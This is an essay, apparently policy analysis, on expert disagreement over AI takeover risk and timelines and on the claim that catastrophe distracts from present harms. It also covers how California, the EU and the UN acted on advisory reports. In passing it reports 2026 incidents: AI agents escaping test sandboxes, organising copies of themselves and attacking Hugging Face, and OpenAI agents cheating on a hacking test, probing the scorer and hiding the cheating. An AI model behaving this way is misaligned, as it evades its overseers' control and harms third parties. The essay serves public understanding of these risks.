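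The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. When AI finds a flaw that experts and automated tools had missed for 27 years, it has added something that a search engine could not. Kapoor and Narayanan now single out cyberattack as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out on their own. They think agents will plausibly shift the advantage from defenders to attackers, and that the evidence, though uncertain, already warrants urgent action. They call for similar investment in defences against other specific risks, including biological ones. They still reject the belief that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself and that an endless list of dangers would follow from it.

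Comparing AI with existing tools makes sense for crimes that people can already commit, but not for loss of control. No search engine has ever disobeyed its owner and organised hundreds of copies of itself, so AI adds the entire risk of losing control of AI agents. Doubters who want to call that risk small need a different argument, such as LeCun's.

### Current systems lack an ability they would need

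LeCun argues that today's systems lack something essential. Most of them use large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thinks such models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that developers need a completely different approach. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, but he did not rule out the current approach.

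The missing ability is a *world model*, which would let a system predict how its actions will change its surroundings. LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that AI can prove theorems and pass professional examinations, but robots still struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports his view that language models lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect.

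He drew the conclusion about danger at the same event. According to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and gave several reasons:

- Current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already built up.
- AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so an all-powerful system will not suddenly appear.
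- Developers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers.
- With proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

The exception for mathematics and software is large. In 2023, as Patel recalls, a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Software is also the field in which a rogue agent would do its first damage, since breaking into a server requires no physical skill.

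Some doubters now say that AI lacks a different ability. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This example shows that AI can do a great deal while lacking something important, which weakens the argument that the lack protects us. It doesn't show that AI could run a laboratory or outwit a government without the ability.

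In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun himself said that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences was a very bad method, and that "it might be dangerous". A system without a world model may therefore be unable to carry out a long plan against humanity but more likely to cause an accident. LeCun thinks the solution is to build systems with world models, which is AMI Labs' business, and he expects them to act more safely. If he succeeds, though, AI will lose the limitation that now keeps it from taking over, and the public will be relying on his confidence in engineering.

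The summer's incidents have not shaken that confidence. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames them on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. ABC News notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which supports his view. Better sandboxes would probably have stopped these agents. But LeCun's comparison with jets includes the condition that somebody sets proper standards. Jet aircraft became safe because manufacturers and regulators followed demanding standards for decades. That condition appears not to have held for AI in 2026, when several of the leading companies failed to contain their own tests.

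The argument depends most on LeCun's claim that AI improves gradually, because gradual improvement would give people time to react. The main reason to doubt this claim is that AI might take over AI research.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI will eventually do all human work but doubts that this will happen quickly. He discussed this with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode published on 27 November. They disagree mainly about the *software-only singularity*, a scenario in which the supply of computing power stays fixed but AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use it for AI research. Each generation helps to build a better one, until ten years of progress takes about six months. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, because he thinks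 there is too little evidence for a higher figure, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

The best evidence so far is a study by METR, the organisation that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Patel reports that after three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was advancing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI for research. This is a real feedback effect, but it is much smaller than the twentyfold acceleration needed to make ten years of progress in six months. If the rate kept doubling every year, it would take more than three more years to reach twentyfold, though the effect could fade long before then or grow faster.

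Patel thinks mathematics shows which is more likely. AI advanced so quickly there because computers can check proofs, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work. In Patel's view, the same is true of AI research, where researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. AI research may suit AI even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, while AI companies will accept any method that works, even if nobody understands why.

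Sceptics have answered this too. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure, and how to measure it so that a system cannot score well by cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) offers several measures that would be hard to fake, including how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests, but they are only proposals. OpenAI's agents cheated on tasks and tried to learn how the scorer worked, which suggests that Wu has identified a serious obstacle.

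Patel also concedes much to the sceptics. AI is still worse than people at almost everything, he says, and GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". His forecast depends on narrow skill at AI research producing general ability soon afterwards. He points out that methods researchers invented for translation or school mathematics later proved useful nearly everywhere. Nobody has yet seen narrow skill generalise at the speed he expects.

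### Who changed position in 2026, and who did not

Patel's change of mind is the clearest. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up research. He had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models were held back by their poor ability to learn on the job, so he was not looking for a reason to agree with the companies. But his reasons for expecting powerful AI sooner are little evidence of what it would do.

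Twenty years ago, many in the field thought an AI takeover implausible without a long series of warnings, a view the computer scientist Scott Aaronson long shared. They imagined agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving famous problems in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that all of this has now happened. He is scornful of people who would once have called these events a reason to panic but now say they will worry when the next one comes.

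Aaronson's complaint is fair against anyone who named a test and then ignored the result, but it doesn't apply to everyone who remains unconvinced. The old sceptics also predicted that warnings would come before any disaster, and so far they have been right. The warnings should make people take the danger more seriously, but they also count against the idea of a takeover without notice.

Kapoor and Narayanan have backed away from their earlier positions on control and cyberattacks, but they maintain their central claim that AI's effects on society will take decades to unfold. LeCun does not seem to have changed his mind at all. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, LeCun told Fortune that Amodei was "deluded".

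Erdil's timeline has shortened a little. In an earlier interview with Patel, he expected AI that could do every remote job in about 2045, and his median for full automation is now 2040. The shift may be larger than five years, since "full automation" could include physical work. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* conversation, he said that some of his predictions from November 2023 had been too conservative, and that he had been more pessimistic about mathematics than events justified. He treats mathematics as a case that shows less about the rest of the economy, whereas Patel later concluded that he was underestimating AI in general.

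Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is at the other extreme. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

| Person | How soon | How dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Not with language models | "Zero concerns" about extinction |
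| Kapoor and Narayanan | Effects on society spread over decades | Manageable, with enough investment in control |
| Ege Erdil | 2040 for full automation (median), about 20 per cent for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Doubts a catastrophe in the next few years, but wants a serious plan |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50 per cent for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | People probably lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially |
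| Paul Christiano | One in three within a year | An even chance of disaster if companies press ahead at full speed |

Erdil's place in the table is the easiest to misread. He thinks it is too early to pause AI development, which puts him with the doubters, but a "sceptic" in this debate can be more worried than most of the public. He and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between 20 and 50 per cent is not huge, and that either figure is high enough for governments to need a sensible plan. A 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert within about two years would be an extraordinary forecast in almost any other field.

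### What each side would count as evidence

Some of these people have said what would show them to be wrong, and for others it follows from their arguments.

| Who | What would count against them | Said or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI that repeatedly improves itself | Said |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI that clearly beats trained human teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Said, as a prediction that it won't happen |
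| LeCun | A language model that reliably handles unfamiliar physical tasks, or a sudden leap in ability across many fields | Implied |
| Erdil | Research by AI that accelerates many times over without more computing power | Implied |
| Patel | Success in mathematics that fails to carry over to AI research | Implied |
| Kokotajlo | AI research that still needs people in 2030 | Implied |

Kapoor and Narayanan go furthest in describing how they could be wrong. They wrote in 2025 that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. They also planned to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a field. They think such capabilities are necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient, so a warning from the system would test their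 theory but not refute it.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, but allows that it could take until 2028 or 2029. Erdil more modestly expects that by the end of next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such robots would also answer part of LeCun's point about chores.

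Events by 2029 will settle less than one might hope. Suppose that someone today finds Erdil and Kokotajlo equally credible, and takes their chances of an intelligence explosion before then as 20 and 50 per cent. If there is no explosion, that person should raise Erdil's credibility to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62 per cent.

If there is one, Kokotajlo's should rise to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71 per cent.

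Either result would be informative but not decisive. It would be very dangerous to find out who was right only during an explosion.

Nearly all of these tests concern timing, and it is much harder to find an observation that would settle the dispute about danger. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to lead to human extinction, but the only way to test that claim directly is to build superintelligence. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly treat people well, since a system may behave differently once it no longer needs human approval.

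The indirect evidence will come from incidents. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, misbehaviour by AI agents will stay visible and the damage will grow slowly enough for companies to respond, so better control will make each kind of failure rarer even as the agents improve. If the people who expect catastrophe are right, failures will continue at companies that take the known precautions, and investigators will start finding attacks that went unnoticed for months. Either pattern could show up well before 2030, provided companies report their incidents, including the embarrassing ones.

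## The argument that catastrophe is the wrong priority

Someone can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think official bodies should spend their time first on the harm AI is doing now. This argument is about priorities, so it doesn't require catastrophe to be distant or unlikely. LeCun, by contrast, rejects warnings of extinction because he thinks they are false.

### The argument and who makes it

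The argument usually rests on three factual claims and a moral one:

- Governments have limited attention, money and expert staff.
- Warnings about catastrophe draw these away from discrimination, fraud, surveillance and the treatment of workers.
- The warnings flatter the AI companies that issue them, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful.
- People whom AI is already hurting have a stronger claim to help than the possible victims of a disaster that may never come.

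The worry that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms predates ChatGPT. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace it to Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's 2016 article *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They also cite the 2023 essay *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype*, by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender. In June 2023, the editors of the journal Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial. More recently, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have argued that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large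 Language Models* (2026).

Catastrophe may get more attention than its risk warrants partly because it makes a better story. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

The present harms are serious. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes. It also describes court cases alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Many of these harms fall mainly on people who were already disadvantaged, so the moral case for prioritising them is partly about fairness.

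Someone could accept that the risk of catastrophe is real and still put present harms first. Suppose a hypothetical government has $100 million to spend. It could spend the money on present harms and prevent 50 deaths for certain, or on reducing the chance, now 0.1 per cent, of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If the money cuts that chance to 0.09 per cent, it saves 100 lives on average. If it cuts the chance only to 0.098 per cent, it saves 20. The better choice depends on a difference that nobody can measure, so a minister could reasonably prefer the programme whose results are visible.

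### Two official bodies that took this view

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) issued a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk*. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society".

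The statement gives no reasons, but the committee published some that month in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which draws on a public hearing in August. The committee sorted risks into near-term ones that "have already manifested within society", such as algorithmic bias, and long-term ones, such as a superintelligent AI with misaligned values. Experts disagreed about the long-term risks, and "by definition there is more uncertainty" about them because they are not yet present.

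That is a good reason to expect better evidence about present harms, but the evidence about some of them is also poor. The UN panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It also warns that companies may be blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. The case for putting present harms first is therefore stronger for sexual deepfakes, where the victims are known, than for job losses.

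The committee treated catastrophe as possible, citing biological weapons and cyberattacks, and described many catastrophic risks as ordinary ones "taken to their extreme". It also relayed experts' suggestions for outside verification and "kill switches" for rogue systems. "Should not detract" is a weaker demand than "should come second", and a government could meet it by funding work on both catastrophic and ordinary risks.

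In *AI: Our Ambition for France*, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission (2024) answered the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." It argued that existential threats are "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It gave more weight to errors, stereotypes, breaches of confidentiality, cybercrime and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. But it also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, to spot new risks early.

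The commission's reasoning about likelihood is now dated. In March 2024 it saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, but even Kapoor and Narayanan now think that agents may favour attackers. The commission also judged that generative AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. That was a fair reading of the early studies, but it is less certain after Anthropic's later result.

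Neither body fully shares Hanna and Bender's position. If warnings of catastrophe can suit AI companies, official advice to worry less about it can too. The American committee, which included technology company employees, worried about losing sight of AI's opportunities as well as its existing harms. The French commission most feared economic decline, and proposed €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, largely to help France build and use more AI.

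### How much space the two international reports give to each

The claim that catastrophe has not crowded out other subjects is harder to defend for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their focus on the frontier left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Even so, most of the 51 pages on individual risks cover subjects other than biological weapons or loss of control.

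| Risk | Pages, counted from the table of contents |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 |
| Human autonomy | 7 |
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 |
| Reliability | 5 |
| Labour market | 5 |

The first two rows, which concern mainly future harms, take up 15 pages, or 29 per cent. Adding cyberattacks, which are both a present harm and a possible route to catastrophe, brings the share to 43 per cent.

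The UN panel focuses more on present harms. Its *Preliminary Report* sets out findings by domain over 18 pages. Five of those pages cover human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, while three cover security and the environment together, including only a few lines on loss of control. But the executive summary gives present harms and possible catastrophe a paragraph each, of similar length, so a minister who reads only the summary will think the panel gave the two subjects about equal attention.

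Between them, the two reports cover nearly everything on the critics' list. The division of labour works only if governments read both.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, a second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

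Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

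One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the May study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested (p = 0.051). The larger June study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

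Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who studied the problem from a campaigner's perspective, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction are unlikely to have drawn public attention away from those subjects.

The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the experiments show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but this overstates the evidence. The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas ministers hear warnings for years from people who want something from them. More importantly, the ratings involved no trade-off. A participant could give both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for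 AI has to divide them between the two. The Anthropomorphism review likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Do they distract governments?

The evidence on governments is much thinner. What official bodies have chosen to work on offers some clues, and they are mixed.

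The national bodies show little sign of being distracted by existential risk. By May 2024, NAIAC (2024) had produced 18 sets of recommendations, on subjects such as AI literacy, government procurement and civil rights. One of its two formal statements was on existential risk, and in it the committee warned against giving the subject too much attention. The French commission wrote its plan within a year of the 2023 open letters on pausing AI and preventing extinction, but the plan's six main lines of action were training, investment, computing power, data, public research and global governance.

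The international bodies provide better support for the critics. Bengio and colleagues dropped four subjects from their report to focus on the frontier. In July 2026 the UN panel listed the briefs it planned to write, including ones on the environment and on child safety. Its first brief, in September, was about loss of control, which was not on the list. The July break-in was a reasonable cause to change plans, and the panel had said that its list was not exhaustive. But the members had limited time, and they spent it on the subject that critics who make the distraction argument would expect. The second brief, on helping countries benefit from AI, was not on the list either, so catastrophe is not the only subject the panel has put ahead of its planned briefs.

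None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Money for AI safety might otherwise have gone to roads or defence rather than to the victims of biased software. A better test would be to compare countries that set up AI safety institutes with similar countries that did not, and check whether spending on data protection or the enforcement of discrimination law changed afterwards.

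The claim that warnings make companies look good has some support. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, analysts and former government evaluators said Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council on AI.

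But a company can gain from a warning without the warning being false or distracting anyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument step by step. Talk of existential risk may have coincided with more investment in AI, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Companies also worry publicly about immediate harms, because these damage their brands. The paper accepts that distraction is possible when executives push for self-regulation, or when a warning is abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and plays down current harms. The UN panel's September brief does not fit that description, because it examined a real incident and attributed the agents' behaviour to OpenAI's choices.

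### Measures that serve both aims, and where the aims compete

Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate about short-term and long-term AI risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly recommends addressing the two together because they are connected. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the risks of future frontier AI "will include the risks we see today", with potentially larger impact and scale.

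Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, is a good example. Because people prefer answers that agree with them, a system trained on their approval can learn to agree instead of answering accurately. This can encourage paranoid or suicidal thinking in a vulnerable user today. Sycophancy is also a case of goal misspecification, so researchers who learn to prevent it may learn something about controlling more capable systems.

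Several policies also serve both aims:

- *Incident reporting.* One system can collect reports of a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and of an agent that broke out of a test. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain independent databases.
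- *Outside testing.* A law that gives independent testers access to a company's models would let them look for racial bias as well as for dangerous abilities. The UN panel compares this with the assessment of medicines and aircraft.
- *Safety standards.* NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) treats safety as covering both technical failures and "sociotechnical" concerns, which arise from the way people and institutions use a system.

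These policies overlap more in their legal framework than in the staff they need. Testing whether an AI system helps with biological weapons requires virologists and tight security, while testing for discrimination requires data on many groups and languages. An agency that can employ twenty testers still has to decide how many of each kind to hire. Company liability also works better for harms that a company can afford to pay for than for catastrophes.

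In some cases the two aims require opposite policies. With an open-weight model, a hospital in a poorer country can keep its patients' data at home and adapt the system to a local language, and no foreign company can withdraw it. But anyone can also remove the model's safeguards, and its developer can't see how people use it. A government that mainly fears an engineered epidemic therefore has reason to restrict the most capable open models, while one that mainly fears dependence on a few American and Chinese companies has reason to support them.

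Restricting closed models creates a similar conflict. AI companies have limited their strongest cybersecurity models to selected partners, which keeps the models away from most criminals but leaves the companies to decide whose software gets protected first.

Monitoring can make AI safer but less private. A company may have to scan the conversations of millions of users, including some about their health or their employer, to find the rare user who wants help with a weapon. According to the UN panel, there is still no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy.

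## What governments do with the advice

Advisory bodies cannot make rules, so their advice has an effect only if someone with power acts on it. California's legislature has turned part of one expert report on AI into law, and the European Union has given its experts a formal power to issue warnings. After hearing their panel's warnings, UN member states have agreed on little more than further talks. The US government has kept its distance from the international assessments and brought its own AI testers closer to the White House.

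### California: from a veto to a law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut down their models and hire outside auditors. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to advise him.

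Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill but argued for "trust but verify", an approach in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they say. Companies were disclosing little at the time. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing their models' effects once people use them. Bengio and Narayanan both reviewed the draft, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

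Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, drew on the report for Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, compares the bill with the working group's advice and lists what legislators had cut.

| What the working group advised | What Senate Bill 53 does | Taken up? |
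|---|---|---|
| Disclose risks, safeguards and security practices | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Yes |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, and members of the public may report them | Yes |
| Judge models by marginal risk | Ignores risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form | Yes |
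| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Mostly |
| Keep thresholds easy to change | A state department suggests changes every year, but only the legislature can make them | Partly |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Mostly not |
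| Avoid thresholds based on a company's size | The strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| Give outside researchers a legal safe harbour | No such protection | No |
| Disclose how people use the models | No such duty | No |

The largest cut was the requirement for independent audits from 2030, which legislators removed from an earlier version of the bill to meet opponents' objections. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This did not go against the working group's advice, because the group had only listed the advantages and disadvantages of including contractors.

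Legislators also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. For a company that size, the fine would matter mainly because of the bad publicity.

The rules on incidents are narrower than they appear in the table. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or harm on the scale of the bill's definition of catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have caused none of these. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test and tried to hide their cheating, so the company arguably had to report the incident, but its lawyers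 could dispute whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

Such a narrow definition could leave out useful near misses. However, Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, because some reporting systems in other fields had collected so many reports that officials could not pick out the important ones. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of incidents starting in January 2027, and the first should give some idea of whether the definition is too narrow.

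The working group clearly influenced the law. The committee writes that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", quotes the report throughout, and attributes the mixture of mandatory and voluntary incident reporting directly to it. Bommasani and colleagues were building on a recommendation that some of them had helped to write for the US National AI Advisory Committee. Federal advice became state law partly because some of the same people advised both governments.

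Other provisions are weaker evidence of influence. The vetoed bill already included whistleblower protection before the working group existed. The exclusion for publicly available information fits the group's advice on marginal risk, but the committee lists it among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. After the veto, any bill Newsom would sign was likely to be less strict than the first one, regardless of what the experts wrote.

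Both sides also cited the report. Anthropic, which supported the bill, quoted the phrase "trust but verify". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, which wanted changes, quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. This may help explain why the bill kept its disclosure requirements but not its audit requirements, since companies objected less to duties they were already meeting. The law could still be useful if competition later tempts companies to disclose less.

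### The European Union's alert

In the European Union, expert advice can start a legal procedure. The AI Act created a scientific panel of up to sixty independent experts to advise the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Unlike the UN panel's members, these experts publish their declarations of interests. Their strongest power is the "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it works as follows:

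1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk".
2. A simple majority approves the alert (31 experts, if all sixty vote). The alert has to name a contact at the company and give the facts and the reasons.
3. The Commission may then demand information from the company, evaluate the model and request measures to reduce the risk.
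4. The Commission may also designate the model as having systemic risk. The company must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

An alert allows the Commission to act but does not require it to. The panel also has the weaker power to ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. Such a request needs the support of a third of the panel's members, and the AI Office can refuse it.

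The Act already presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. An alert is therefore most useful when a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, or when experts notice a new danger in a model that the rules already cover. Newsom likewise warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the Californian bill covered.

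In mid-2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission expected to start relying on the experts' alerts that August, a year before its formal enforcement powers began. The prospect of an alert was supposed to encourage companies to sign a voluntary code of practice. But the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

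The overview of the panel appeared five weeks after the appointments and mentions no alert, so the panel had apparently not used its power to issue one by early July. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few days later. The attack would have been a difficult first case because the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model.

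### The United Nations: two meetings and a divided vote

The UN panel presented its *Preliminary Report* to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than sixty ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, as its mandate requires.

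Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in these submissions to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, since a country with few engineers and little computing power can improve its own schools and data centres but has almost no influence over a dangerous model in California.

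The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They observed "four areas of emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI holds great promise if its opportunities are weighed against its risks, and another was that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills determine which countries benefit. The summary is the co-chairs' own account of the meeting and does not commit any state to anything.

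Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Several were fairly positive about Geneva, and some thought the panel's report had widened the UN's conversation from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks abstract. The specialists spoke anonymously, and their impressions are weak evidence that the report changed any government's mind. The specialists also pointed out that the panel could outlast the dialogue it was created to inform, because the panel has a three-year mandate and the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

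On 23 September, two days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack, France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Bengio as telling the Council, "The dangers are real and imminent." The panel's brief gives no date for severe loss of control, so "imminent" was Bengio's own judgement, unless he meant only incidents like the one in July.

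He also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), although he had warned in June that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. He was free to give a personal opinion, but diplomats could easily have taken it for the panel's.

The Council's five permanent members agreed that AI carries risks but disagreed about almost everything else. This account of their positions draws on *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency.

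| Country | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| France | Rules that countries write together at the UN, and a global system for governing AI |
| United Kingdom | A single set of global standards, which it will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027 |
| United States | No pause in development and no new global governance structure |
| China | Freedom for every country to choose its own AI, no rival blocs, and more open-source models |
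| Russia | Human control of AI, with each state setting its own rules, and talks between governments by consensus |

Neither account mentions a resolution or a joint statement. The speakers from outside government agreed with each other more than the states did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted ways for states to verify what AI models can do and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. If countries set up an international reporting system, it will be hard to tell whether the panel or the companies persuaded them.

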